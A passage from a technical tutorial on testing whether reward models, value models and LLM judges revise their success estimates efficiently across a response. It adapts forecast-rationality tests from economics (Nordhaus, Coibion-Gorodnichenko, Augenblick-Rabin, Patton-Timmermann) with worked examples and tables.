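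The auditor can separate the two faults by regressing the terminal error on both $S_t$ and $S_{t-1}$. For the slow scorer, the error equals $S_t - S_{t-1}$ on average, so the coefficients are 1 and −1. For the compressed scorer, it equals $S_t - 0.5$ on average, so they are 1 and 0. This test works only from the second checkpoint onward, because at the first checkpoint the previous estimate is always 0.5. Coibion and Gorodnichenko ran the same kind of regression on forecasts of US inflation and obtained coefficients of 1.24 and −1.27, the pattern expected from slow updating.

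### Noise that looks like over-reaction

Suppose now that a scorer's estimates are right on average but include independent noise, so that $S_t = M_t + e_t$, where $e_t$ has mean zero and variance $v$. If $e_t$ happens to be positive, it raises the latest revision. It also lowers the next revision and the terminal error by the same amount, because both start from $S_t$. With $\tau^2$ as the variance of the true revision, the Nordhaus and Coibion-Gorodnichenko slopes are both

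$$\frac{-v}{\tau^2 + 2v},$$

and the Martingale Score is $-v/(\mathrm{Var}(M_t) + v)$. All three are negative, although the scorer responds to the evidence by exactly the right amount on average.

The next table compares four scorers at the first checkpoint of the two-method problem. The noisy scorer is off by 0.15 in a random direction at every reading, including the one at the start.

| Scorer | Nordhaus slope | Coibion-Gorodnichenko slope | Martingale Score |
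|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closes half the gap each time | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always half as far from 0.5 as it should be | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Truth plus or minus 0.15 at random | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.20 |

Placing checkpoints close together makes the problem worse, because the true revisions shrink while the noise stays the same size. If the true revisions had a standard deviation of 0.03 instead of 0.3, the noisy scorer's Nordhaus slope would be −0.49. Independent noise alone cannot push the slope below −0.5.

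A prompted judge that samples its grade is noisy because it can grade the same prefix differently each time. A reward model usually gives the same prefix the same score, but that score may still change with irrelevant details, such as whether the prefix ends in a comma. These changes violate strong efficiency because they depend on the text, so someone could learn to predict their reversal. They also affect steering, because choosing the highest estimate favours candidates whose noise happens to raise their scores. Averaging several estimates reduces noise, whereas correcting a scorer that overreacts requires making it less sensitive to new text.

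The most direct way to separate the two is to take two readings with independent noise, for instance by sampling the judge's grade twice. The auditor computes the revision from one reading and the terminal error from the other. The same noise then no longer enters both sides of the regression, so any remaining negative slope comes from something the readings share. For a reward model, a second copy trained from a different random seed can provide the other reading, although the two copies may share some noise.

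Comparing revisions two steps apart takes less work but is less conclusive. The revisions $R_t$ and $R_{t+2}$ share no estimate, so independent noise gives them a correlation of zero. The slow scorer gives a slope of $(1-g)^2$, or 0.25 in the example. However, a scorer that exaggerates each piece of news and corrects itself at the next checkpoint also gives a correlation of zero, so this test can't distinguish that kind of over-reaction from noise.

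Noise can also hide under-reaction. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.106 to the slow scorer's readings lowers its Nordhaus slope from 0.5 to zero. Its Coibion-Gorodnichenko slope falls from 1 to 0.25 but stays positive, because the terminal error contains the whole remaining correction, not just the next part. An auditor who finds a Nordhaus slope near zero should therefore run the Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression before concluding that the scorer is efficient.

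### Under-reaction in the consensus, over-reaction in individuals

Nordhaus tested forecasts of the macroeconomy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found positively correlated revisions in 50 of 51 tests. Earlier, Nordhaus and Durlauf had studied about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 by four major forecasters and their consensus. They concluded that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as they would if they disliked large, rapid changes.

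Coibion and Gorodnichenko offered another explanation. They analysed the *consensus*, meaning the average forecast across a panel, and found a slope $\beta$ of 1.23 for US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, with a standard error of 0.50. This slope implies that forecasters leave a weight of $\beta/(1+\beta)$, or 0.55, on the old forecast. Two models of rational forecasters predict such a slope. In one, only some forecasters update each period, and in the other, each forecaster sees a private and imperfect signal.

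The average forecast can under-react even when no individual forecaster does. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent numbers, each +1 or −1. One forecaster sees the first number and the other sees the second. Each forecasts that the outcome will equal the number they see, because the unseen number averages zero. Neither forecaster's revision predicts their own error. But if both numbers are +1, the consensus moves from 0 to 1 and the outcome is 2, and if both are −1, the consensus moves to −1 and the outcome is −2. The consensus always moves half as far as it should, so its Coibion-Gorodnichenko slope is 1.

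Forecasters might also deliberately smooth their forecasts to avoid seeming inconsistent. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that a forecaster who minimises squared error plus $\alpha$ times the squared revision will have a slope of $\alpha$. They doubted that this explained their result, partly because academics had a smaller slope than commercial banks even though academics' forecasts were meant for outside readers. The same algebra applies to a prefix scorer trained with a penalty on jumps between neighbouring estimates. With $\alpha = 1$, and ignoring the effect of each estimate on the next penalty, each new estimate would move halfway from the previous estimate to the scorer's best current prediction.

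Comparing consensus forecasts with individual ones helps to separate these explanations. Dovern and colleagues collected 188,639 individual forecasts of growth in 36 economies and ran the Nordhaus regression on both the individual forecasts and their averages. At the shortest horizon, the slope was 0.40 for the averages and 0.20 for the individual forecasts. Averaging therefore accounted for about half of the apparent sluggishness, but individual forecasters also under-reacted. Between 80% and 90% of them changed their forecasts within any three months, so they were not simply leaving old forecasts in place.

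In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the Coibion-Gorodnichenko regression on 22 series from two surveys of US forecasters. The consensus slope was positive in 17 series, but the pooled individual slope was negative in 14. For industrial production, the consensus slope was 0.71 and the individual slope was −0.16. Bordalo and colleagues explain this with a model in which each forecaster exaggerates private news by roughly half but doesn't see what the others know, so the consensus can still move too little.

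The finding doesn't hold for every variable, even in their own data. Individual forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates under-reacted. For real growth, the variable that Dovern and colleagues studied, the individual-level slope was −0.15 in one survey and 0.11 in the other, and neither was significant at the 5% level.

Noise could produce the negative individual slopes, since averaging across a panel removes most of it from the consensus. Bordalo and colleagues checked this by using the revision of a forecast for one quarter to predict the error of a forecast for a different quarter, so that noise specific to one forecast could not produce the slope. The slopes were still negative. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, estimated that noise makes up 10% to 30% of the mean squared error in professional inflation forecasts. To explain the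 published individual slopes, most of that noise would have to be errors in recording what the forecasters believed. Juodis and Kučinskas thought this unlikely, because some of the noise is probably real randomness in the forecasters' beliefs.

### Why an ensemble of scorers is different

Developers often average several scorers into an ensemble. It looks like a panel of forecasters, but its members all read the same prefix. If each of $K$ members returns the true conditional mean given that prefix, so does their average. More generally, the ensemble's terminal error is the average of its members' errors:

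$$Y - \bar S_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(Y - S_t^{k}\big).$$

If every member is strongly efficient, none of these errors is correlated with anything in the prefix, and neither is their average. The average error is therefore uncorrelated with the ensemble's latest revision, which anyone with the prefix and the scorers can compute. In a survey, no forecaster knows the consensus revision when making a forecast, so the consensus can fail the test even if every forecaster is efficient. But if an ensemble of scorers under-reacts, at least one member is not strongly efficient.

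If an ensemble's scorers all read the same text and their average under-reacts to it, some of them must be ignoring useful text. One scorer might detect only arithmetic slips and another only missing cases, and each might be right on average given what it detects. Their average would still under-react, like that of the two forecasters who each saw one number, because each scorer uses only part of the evidence. The auditor should treat this as a defect in the scorers, since both had all the evidence. An ensemble is more like a survey of forecasters when its members receive different inputs, for example if only one of them can see the results of running the code.

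Averaging reduces independent noise. In the table above, a single noisy scorer had a Nordhaus slope of −0.17. An average of nine such scorers would have one-ninth of the noise variance and a slope of −0.03. A negative slope that nearly disappears when scorers are averaged is therefore a sign of noise.

### Mistakes in running the regressions

These regressions, like the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, need a separate slope for each checkpoint. Dovern and colleagues found that the consensus slope for advanced economies fell from 0.94 thirteen months before the end of the target year to 0.37 one month before. They measured each revision over three months and spaced the revisions three months apart so that none overlapped.

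Lasting bias on some prompts can look like under-reaction. Suppose a scorer's estimates for geometry problems start too high and fall by 0.05 at every checkpoint toward the correct value, while its estimates for other problems don't drift. Revisions on geometry problems are below average throughout, so the pooled Nordhaus slope is positive even if the scorer handles each new step correctly. Bordalo and colleagues describe the same effect among forecasters, where optimists' forecasts stay too high even as they keep revising them down.

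A common remedy in economics is to subtract each forecaster's own average, which economists call a fixed effect. Subtracting each *response's* average revision is a mistake, because that average includes revisions that haven't happened yet at the checkpoint. With only two revisions per response, the deviations from their mean are always equal and opposite, so the Nordhaus slope is −1 for any scorer. With $T$ revisions, all equally variable, an efficient scorer's slope comes out near

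$$-\frac{1}{T-1},$$

or −0.11 for ten revisions. The Martingale Score suffers more, with a bias of about $-3/(T+1)$, or −0.27. Dovern and colleagues expected only a modest bias from their fixed effects because their series were long, but few responses have that many checkpoints. The auditor can instead add the topic and the starting estimate to the regression as predictors, since both are known in advance.

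A slope of zero may also result from two errors that cancel. Suppose 80% of revisions are ±0.1, in response to weak evidence, and 20% are ±0.2, in response to strong evidence. The next revision averages −0.04 after a small rise, so the scorer over-reacted, and +0.08 after a large rise, so it under-reacted. Falls work the same way with the signs reversed. The slope is −0.4 among small revisions and +0.4 among large ones, but exactly zero in the pooled data.

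To check whether the latest revision predicts the next one, the auditor groups the latest revisions into bins by size and direction, then plots the average next revision in each bin, with error bars clustered by prompt. If the scorer is efficient, all the points lie near zero. The auditor should fix the bin edges before looking at the results. Dovern and colleagues have preliminary evidence of a different pattern among economic forecasters, who smoothed their largest revisions less than their ordinary ones.

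### Drift in what language models believe

Two studies have tested whether language models' beliefs satisfy the martingale property. He and colleagues examined beliefs that models express while reasoning, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, examined the probabilities from which models sample their answers. Neither study tested a reward or value model, so they are useful here mainly for their methods.

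He and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to forecast real events, assess disputed opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and predict whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with no system prompt, one that encouraged critical thinking, or one that told them to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o then acted as a judge and assigned a probability to the proposition after each step.

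With step-by-step reasoning, the Martingale Score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper acceptance and 0.103 for disputed opinions. At a score of 0.037, beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 would move about 0.02 further apart with each step. The critical-thinking prompt made little difference overall; the average score was 0.072 with it and 0.075 with no prompt. In debates about forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

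He and colleagues call a positive score "belief entrenchment", a tendency to favour an existing opinion regardless of the evidence, but the score alone can't establish that tendency. Suppose a stated belief rises from 0.6 to 0.7 during reasoning. If such propositions turn out true 70% of the time, the early belief was too cautious and the reasoning improved it. If they turn out true 60% of the time, the reasoning made the model overconfident. The score is positive in both cases, so outcomes are needed to distinguish them. On the forecasting questions, which had outcomes, scores further from zero went with less accurate final probabilities. He and colleagues did not find this relationship for paper acceptance.

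The judge may also have created some of the drift. Its prompt contained all the reasoning steps at once, with an instruction to base each belief only on the current and earlier steps. If the judge didn't follow this perfectly, its early beliefs would lean toward the model's eventual conclusion. In the two-method problem, suppose the judge looks ahead and moves its first estimate halfway to the next one. When the truth is 0.8, it returns 0.9 if the next estimate will be 1.0, and 0.7 if it will be 0.6. The higher estimate then rises and the lower one falls. Over both methods, the Martingale Score is 0.1, which is as large as the averages in the study, although the beliefs would have no drift if the judge didn't look ahead.

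Two human evaluators' scores correlated well with those of the judge, GPT-4o (0.88 and 0.72), but the evaluators did the task the same way, so their agreement doesn't rule out that the judge used later steps to score earlier ones. Revealing the steps to the judge one at a time would rule this out.

Kim and colleagues avoided a judge by using multiple-choice questions, where a model's probability for each option can be read directly from its output. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers kept in the context. The model's own answers add no outside evidence, so its average probability for each option should stay the same from one answer to the next. On a commonsense question, Llama's averages shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

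Putting a few independently sampled answers in the prompt before the sequence began reduced the drift on questions from three benchmarks. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones reduced the drift further.

Calibration did not always improve when drift fell. On CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, adding five sampled answers to Llama's prompt raised its accuracy from 50% to 78%, which matched its accuracy when it answered each question once, but its expected calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20. On TinyMMLU, a small test of general knowledge, the same change lowered the error from 0.18 to 0.13. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for coherent beliefs but does not make them accurate.

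## Comparing how much estimates move with how much uncertainty they remove

A scorer can be calibrated at every checkpoint and still give estimates that are inconsistent from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose a scorer for the two-method problem uses only the latest step. At the first checkpoint it returns 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the choice of method. At the second it returns 0.7 or 0.3, depending on whether the main calculation went well, and these are the correct success rates given only that information. The Mincer-Zarnowitz slope is 1 at both checkpoints. Yet an estimate of 0.8 falls to 0.5 on average, because the second estimate ignores the method. Augenblick and Rabin designed a test that detects estimates that keep changing like this without getting closer to 0 or 1.

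### The movement identity

When the final judgment is 1 or 0, an estimate of $p$ implies that the judgment has variance $p(1-p)$. Augenblick and Rabin use this variance to measure uncertainty. It is 0.25 at an estimate of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. *Movement* is the sum of squared revisions. For an efficient scorer, expected movement over any stretch of the response equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

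To prove this, take one revision and subtract the fall in uncertainty from the squared revision. The squares of $S_{t+1}$ cancel, and the rest factorises:

$$(S_{t+1}-S_t)^2 - \big[S_t(1-S_t) - S_{t+1}(1-S_{t+1})\big] = (2S_t-1)(S_t-S_{t+1}).$$

This difference is the *excess movement*. The first factor is known at checkpoint $t$, and the second averages zero if the scorer is efficient, so their product also averages zero. Summing over revisions gives the same result for longer stretches.

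The right-hand side is positive when an estimate above 0.5 falls or an estimate below 0.5 rises. A positive average therefore means estimates tend to revert toward 0.5, and a negative average means they tend to move away from it. The Martingale Score measures the same tendency with the opposite sign. If revisions average zero, the average excess movement is −2 times the score times the variance of the estimates. But excess movement also has a benchmark, because the initial uncertainty determines how much movement to expect.

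In the two-method problem, an ideal scorer uses up that budget as follows:

| Stretch | Average squared revision | Average uncertainty before | Average uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to first checkpoint | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| First to second checkpoint | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Second checkpoint to final judgment | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Whole response | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The total doesn't depend on how often the auditor reads the scorer. Without the first checkpoint, the average squared revisions are 0.13 and 0.12, which again add up to 0.25.

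The movement in a single response can be far from the average. A response whose estimates go 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and that ends in a right answer has a movement of 0.13, while one whose estimates go 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and that ends in a wrong answer has 0.49. Only extremely high movement in a single response is evidence of a fault. Augenblick and Rabin prove that an efficient series starting at 0.5 has less than a 5% chance of moving more than about 2.07 in total, which is about eight times the average. There is no matching lower limit, because a response can reach a right answer through many tiny rises.

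The identity also holds from any later checkpoint onward, so a prefix with a success probability of 0.9 has an expected remaining movement of 0.09. Zhao and colleagues use this form in training robots. They stop penalising the actions in a failed attempt after a certain point, and they bound how much this distorts the training signal. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, where $P$ is the success probability at that point. It shrinks slowly as $P$ approaches zero, since the square root is still about 0.1 when $P$ is 1%. The bound also assumes that the stopping point is chosen using only what has happened by then, whereas their system chooses it after reviewing the whole video.

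### Running the test

For each response, the auditor adds up the squared revisions, including the last one to the final judgment, and subtracts the starting uncertainty $S_0(1-S_0)$. The test statistic is the average of these differences over all responses, divided by its standard error clustered by prompt. If the scorer is efficient and the sample is large enough, the statistic follows a standard normal distribution.

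The number of responses is a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough, because a thousand responses with tiny revisions can contain very little information. Augenblick and Rabin instead require a total movement of at least 3 across the sample. They chose this figure after simulating more than 300,000 mixtures of revisions that an efficient forecaster could make. At that threshold, a test at the 5% level wrongly rejected efficiency less than 7.5% of the time for 93% of the mixtures. On average, reaching the threshold takes 12 responses that start at 0.5, or about 300 that start at 0.99. The rule also guards against the problem of rare failures, since with one fatal error per thousand responses, a sample of 500 has an expected movement of only 0.5. Applying the rule to one response per prompt is safer, because related responses carry less information.

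Augenblick and Rabin also report a *normalised ratio*, the average movement divided by the average fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1.2 means the estimates move 20% more than they should for the uncertainty they remove. The auditor should divide one average by the other rather than averaging the ratios for individual responses, which can be very large when the first estimate is near 0 or 1.

All the scorers in the next table start at 0.5 in the two-method problem, so each should have a total movement of 0.25.

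| Scorer | Average movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Closes half the gap each time | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Always half as far from 0.5 as it should be | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Jumps to 0.95 or 0.05 at first, then is correct | 0.39 | 1.54 |
| Considers only the latest step | 0.43 | 1.72 |

With 2,000 responses to different prompts, the ideal scorer's ratio would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.02, so the test would easily detect all four faults. The compressed scorer fails the test only because the series includes the final judgment.

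The ratio gives the direction of the fault but not its cause, since over-reaction and forgetting both push it above 1. In theory, comparing the scorer with an ideal forecaster who has the same evidence can tell them apart. Augenblick and Rabin show that a forecaster who over-reacts ends up too certain, while one who forgets stays too uncertain. Economists rarely know what the ideal forecaster would believe, but a language-model auditor can estimate it with rollouts. In the example, the scorer that jumps too far has an uncertainty of 0.05 at the first checkpoint, where the ideal is 0.16. The scorer that forgets has an uncertainty of 0.21 at the second checkpoint, where the ideal is 0.12.

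For faults of this kind, the movement test can be much more powerful than a test for correlated revisions. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who received a series of clues, each pointing to the truth 75% of the time. When the forecasters gave each clue 85% of its proper weight, the movement test detected the fault in 63% of samples of 100 series, and the correlation test in 14%. Augenblick and Rabin chose biases that pull estimates toward or away from 0.5, which their test is well suited to detect. They expect the correlation test to do better when a forecaster over-reacts and corrects itself in the next period.

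### Errors that leave the ratio at 1

When the estimate is exactly 0.5, the factor $2S_t-1$ is zero, so the excess is zero wherever the estimate goes next. A scorer could move from 0.5 to 0.75 on every response, and the test would not detect it. This matters for scorers that convert a ratio of two language models' probabilities into a supposed chance of success, because they start every response at 0.5. A scorer that returns 0.5 until the answer appears also has a ratio of movement to uncertainty removed of 1, even if 90% of the responses succeed.

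The test also often misses a general bias in one direction. When all the estimates drift down, those above 0.5 add to the excess and those below 0.5 subtract from it. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the forecasters updated correctly but started at 0.6 when the true probability was 0.5. With 100 series, the movement test rejected 6% of the time, hardly more than it would for a perfect forecaster, while a simple test of the average revision rejected 52% of the time. The auditor should therefore always report the average revision and terminal error as well.

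Early and late errors can cancel, as they can in pooled regressions, so it helps to calculate the excess separately for each checkpoint. Like any test of weak efficiency, this one can fail to detect a scorer that consistently ignores some of the text.

### Forecasters, baseball and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of probabilities. The first came from a tournament in which volunteers forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction was 1.20, and 64% of the forecasters had positive excess movement. The tendency persisted within individuals. Among forecasters who made an above-average number of judgments, excess movement in the first half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Random reporting errors could explain the result only if they had a standard deviation of about 0.13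 at a belief of 0.5, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly high.

The second set came from FanGraphs, a baseball website that gives each team's chance of winning after every play. Its algorithm looks up how often teams won from similar positions over about ten years. Across 11,753 games, the ratio was 0.931, so the probabilities moved slightly too little. Augenblick and Rabin suggest three reasons. Baseball may have changed over those ten years, some positions may have too few past games for a reliable estimate, and the algorithm may drop information it used earlier, such as how the teams reached the current score. A change in the game fits the result better than unreliable estimates, which would add noise and push the ratio above 1. A scorer trained on an older model's responses could be out of date in the same way.

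The third set contained more than 7 million prices from Betfair, a British betting exchange, during 286,257 contests. The ratio was 1.046, and it fell to 1.012 after Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades, whose prices are noisier. Market prices came much closer to efficiency than individual forecasters did, although prices aren't strictly anyone's beliefs.

### How rollout noise inflates movement

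Noise in the estimate $S_t$ appears in both factors of the excess, $2S_t-1$ and $S_t-S_{t+1}$. If the noise is independent and has variance $v$, it adds $2v$ to the expected excess of the next revision.

Rollout averages are particularly noisy. Near a success probability of 0.5, an average of eight rollouts has a variance of about 0.031, so noise adds about 0.06 of excess movement per step. Over four steps this adds 0.25, which equals the total movement expected from efficient estimates for a response that starts at 0.5. In the two-method problem, replacing the ideal estimates with averages of eight rollouts raises the ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction from 1 to 1.61, although the true probabilities are a martingale.

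Augenblick and Rabin found that smaller errors raise the ratio only slightly. In their simulation, it rose to 1.02 when 95% of readings at a true belief of 0.5 fell within a band 0.1 wide, and to 1.08 when the band was 0.2 wide. For eight rollouts, the band is about 0.7 wide.

An auditor who wants to remove the noise can split the rollouts at each checkpoint into two independent batches, A and B, and calculate

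$$(2S_t^A-1)(S_t^B-S_{t+1}^B).$$

The noise in one batch is unrelated to the noise in the other, so this product averages zero when the underlying probabilities have no drift. Swapping the batches and averaging the two results uses the data more fully. To estimate the true movement itself, the auditor can multiply batch A's revision by batch B's revision instead of squaring either one.

With only one batch, the auditor can subtract an estimate of the false excess from each revision. For $K$ rollouts with average $\hat V$, that estimate is $2\hat V(1-\hat V)/(K-1)$. Using fewer checkpoints also helps, because every noisy reading adds false excess without changing the budget. Augenblick and Rabin kept only one Betfair price per minute for this reason.

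Whether to remove the noise depends on the purpose of the audit. If a system makes decisions using averages of eight rollouts, the noise affects those decisions, and the uncorrected ratio describes the estimates it uses. The corrected ratio is appropriate when rollouts serve only as a benchmark for another scorer.

### Rewards without a fixed scale

For a reward score that can take any value, movement alone can't show whether the estimates are efficient. Suppose an estimate of 0 rises to 1 with probability 0.99 and falls to −99 with probability 0.01. From 1, it returns to 0 with probability 0.99 and jumps to 100 with probability 0.01. In both cases the average next estimate equals the current one, so the series has no drift, yet it has a 90% chance of moving between 0 and 1 ten times in a row. Augenblick and Rabin prove more generally that any series of estimates, however erratic, is likely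 under some set of possible outcomes. Estimates of the probability of a 0-or-1 outcome don't have this problem, because the probability determines the outcome's variance.

The identity still holds if the auditor replaces $p(1-p)$ with the conditional variance of the final score given the prefix. Over a whole response, the expected movement then equals the variance of the final score given the prompt. The auditor can estimate that variance by sampling several responses to each prompt and computing the sample variance of their final scores. The arbitrary constant that a reward model adds for each prompt cancels from both sides.

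When final scores are known to lie between $l$ and $h$, the auditor can at least check movement against an upper bound, since the expected movement of efficient estimates cannot exceed $(h-S_0)(S_0-l)$. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 and starts at 6 should therefore have an average movement of at most $4 \times 5 = 20$. A higher average would show a fault, but a judge could stay within the bound and still be inefficient.

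### Error and variance across checkpoints

Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derived further conditions that link efficient forecasts made at different distances from the outcome. For a prefix scorer, three of them are useful:

- The mean squared terminal error must not grow as the prefix gets longer.
- The variance of the estimates across responses must not fall.
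- The covariance between a revision and the final judgment must equal the variance of the revision.

The first condition holds because a forecaster could always repeat the previous estimate. The second holds because an efficient estimate is uncorrelated with its own error, so the variance of the estimates and the mean squared error add up to the variance of the final judgment, and one must rise when the other falls. The third holds because the final judgment is the sum of the old estimate, the revision and the remaining error. An efficient revision is uncorrelated with the other two parts, so its covariance with the final judgment equals its own variance.

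The ideal scorer in the two-method problem satisfies all three:

| Checkpoint | Mean squared error | Variance of estimates | Variance of latest revision | Its covariance with the final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | 0 | – | – |
| First | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Final judgment | 0 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The scorer that uses only the latest step violates the first two conditions at the second checkpoint, where its squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.21 and the variance of its estimates falls from 0.09 to 0.04. Separate calibration checks would miss these violations. Patton and Timmermann prove more generally that the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression and the variance conditions can each detect faults that the other misses.

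Under-reaction is harder to find this way. The compressed scorer satisfies the first two conditions, because its squared error falls at every checkpoint and its variance rises. It fails the third, because its first revision has a variance of 0.0225 but a covariance of 0.045 with the final judgment. Patton and Timmermann's version of the third condition requires only that the variance be at most twice the covariance, so a very noisy scorer would fail it but the compressed one would pass.

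To test the equality at all checkpoints together, Patton and Timmermann propose one regression of the final judgment on the first estimate and every later revision:

$$Y = a + b_0S_0 + b_1R_1 + b_2R_2 + \dots + e.$$

Efficiency requires an intercept of 0 and slopes of 1. The slopes also show which revisions were at fault. In the two-method problem, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both 2 for the compressed scorer. They are 1 and 2 for the scorer that closes half the gap each time, because the second revision makes up for the first but is too small. The slopes are 2 and 1 for the scorer that considers only the latest step, because the second revision wrongly cancels the first.

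In Patton and Timmermann's simulations, this regression detected noise much more often than the condition on squared errors did. With 100 observations, equal amounts of noise in forecasts at four horizons, and tests at the 10% level, the regression detected the noise more than 99% of the time, while the squared-error condition detected it 5% of the time. A joint test combining separate Mincer-Zarnowitz regressions was unreliable in such small samples. With eight horizons, it rejected perfect forecasts more than 80% of the time. This is less of a concern for an auditor with thousands of independent prompts, but the auditor should still check any joint test on a simulated efficient scorer.

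The inequalities need a joint test of their own, because with many checkpoints, chance alone may make the squared error rise somewhere. Let $\hat d_j$ be the measured fall in mean squared error from checkpoint $j$ to the next, and $\mathrm{SE}_j$ its clustered standard error. A suitable statistic counts only the violations:

$$Q = \sum_j \min\!\left(0,\ \frac{\hat d_j}{\mathrm{SE}_j}\right)^2.$$

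The auditor then resamples whole prompts with replacement, recalculates each fall, and subtracts the original $\hat d_j$ from it, so that the resampled data represent a scorer whose error neither rises nor falls. If the original $Q$ exceeds 95% of the resampled values, the auditor rejects efficiency. The test is conservative when the true error falls steeply, because the resampling assumes it is flat. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) uses bootstrap critical values in a similar test for forecasts of quantiles, such as the median. It measures error with the loss that the quantile minimises, so an auditor can apply the idea to a scorer that reports medians, even though medians have no martingale property. Patton and Timmermann mainly use an older method by Wolak, which calculates critical values from a mixture of chi-squared distributions. They also combine different kinds of test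 with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

Both sides of each comparison must contain the same responses. Suppose half the problems are easy, with a success probability of 0.95, and their responses finish after one checkpoint. The other half have a success probability of 0.5, and their responses continue without any new evidence. A perfect scorer's mean squared error is 0.15 over all the responses at the first checkpoint and 0.25 over those still running at the second. Keeping the finished responses, with an error of zero, lowers the second figure to 0.125. Patton and Timmermann give an economic example. US growth became much steadier around 1984, so a forecast of 1983 growth made one year ahead could have a larger expected error than a forecast of 1985 growth made three years ahead. Comparing forecasts of the same year avoids the problem.

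Their tests of the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts show the benefit of using several horizons. The forecasts covered US growth and two measures of inflation from the early 1980s to 2000, and were made up to five quarters ahead. In the sample where every quarter had forecasts at all six horizons, the ordinary regression at the shortest horizon did not reject efficiency for any of the three series, but a combination of all the tests rejected it for all three. For one of the inflation measures, the forecasts varied more at long horizons than at short ones, the opposite of what efficient forecasts should do.

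## Searching for other predictors of revisions and monitoring a scorer over time

A scorer can pass every test that uses only its past estimates and still fail to use information visible in the response. In the two-method problem, for example, the scorer that returns 0.5 until the answer appears doesn't take the choice of method into account. To catch such faults, the auditor has to test for strong efficiency by checking whether anything visible in the prefix helps predict the next revision.

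### One equation for each predictor

As before, $Z_t$ is anything computed from the prefix at checkpoint $t$, and $R_{t+1}$ is the next revision, including the last one to the final judgment. Strong efficiency requires

$$E[Z_t\,R_{t+1}] = 0 \quad \text{for every such } Z_t.$$

Econometricians call each of these equations a *moment condition*. Setting $Z_t = 1$ tests whether the average revision is zero. Setting $Z_t$ to the latest revision gives a version of the Nordhaus test. Setting it to 1 when the prefix contains a bulleted list and 0 otherwise tests whether formatting predicts revisions.

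Jia and Zhou (2022), in *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, studied the same equations in reinforcement learning, where they call them *martingale orthogonality conditions*. They prove that a series satisfies all of the conditions only if it is a martingale. To prove this in discrete time, let $D_t = E[R_{t+1} \mid H_t]$ be the drift after a given prefix, and choose $Z_t$ to be +1 where the drift is positive and −1 where it is negative. Then $E[Z_t R_{t+1}] = E|D_t|$, which is zero only if there is no drift after any prefix. So if a scorer drifts, some predictor will reveal it, but the auditor doesn't know in advance which one. Testing a finite list of predictors can therefore detect drift but can't rule it out.

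Training already enforces some of these conditions. Temporal-difference learning, which pulls each estimate toward the next one, solves them for particular choices of $Z_t$. In its simplest form, Jia and Zhou show, $Z_t$ is the gradient of the estimate with respect to the model's parameters. Training on final judgments has a similar effect. Suppose the scorer's last layer computes a weighted sum of features $h_t$. At the weights that minimise squared error, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so

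$$E[h_t\,(Y - S_t)] = 0,$$

averaged over all the training tokens. A linear test that uses those features on the training data will therefore find almost nothing. The auditor is more likely to find drift by using features from earlier layers, examining each checkpoint separately, or testing on new prompts.

The conditions concern the direction of revisions, so making revisions small does not ensure that they hold. In one of Jia and Zhou's examples, the correct estimate is the current position of a random walk. They fit a simple formula that can produce the correct estimate, choosing its parameter to minimise the squared revisions. The resulting estimates have the wrong sign for the first third of the walk.

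### Which features to test

| Predictor | Why it might predict a revision |
|---|---|
| Token position | A standard reward model learns to score only the end of a response |
| Length so far, at the end of a given step | The scorer may treat length as a sign of quality |
| Formatting, such as headings and lists | The scorer may give credit for an outline before the content appears |
| Hedging, such as "perhaps" | The scorer may mistake caution for error, or for care |
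| Stated confidence | The scorer may believe a claim because the response asserts it firmly |
| Agreement with the user | Raters may like agreement even when the user is wrong |
| Topic of the prompt | The scorer's training data may cover some topics poorly |
| The scorer's hidden states | They may contain evidence that the output layer doesn't use |

Some of these reasons have published support. *λ-GRPO* (2025) cites a finding that reward models and preference datasets often favour longer responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian and Kirk (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token response to a set of value-laden prompts. The models overvalued common tokens, and their scores depended heavily on the prompt's framing. An auditor could therefore add the frequency of the latest token and the wording of the prompt to the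 list. The entries on hedging, confidence and agreement are conjectures to test.

A scorer can correctly predict its own final score even when that score is biased, so the auditor should test length, formatting and agreement against an independent label wherever one exists.

### Drift with position

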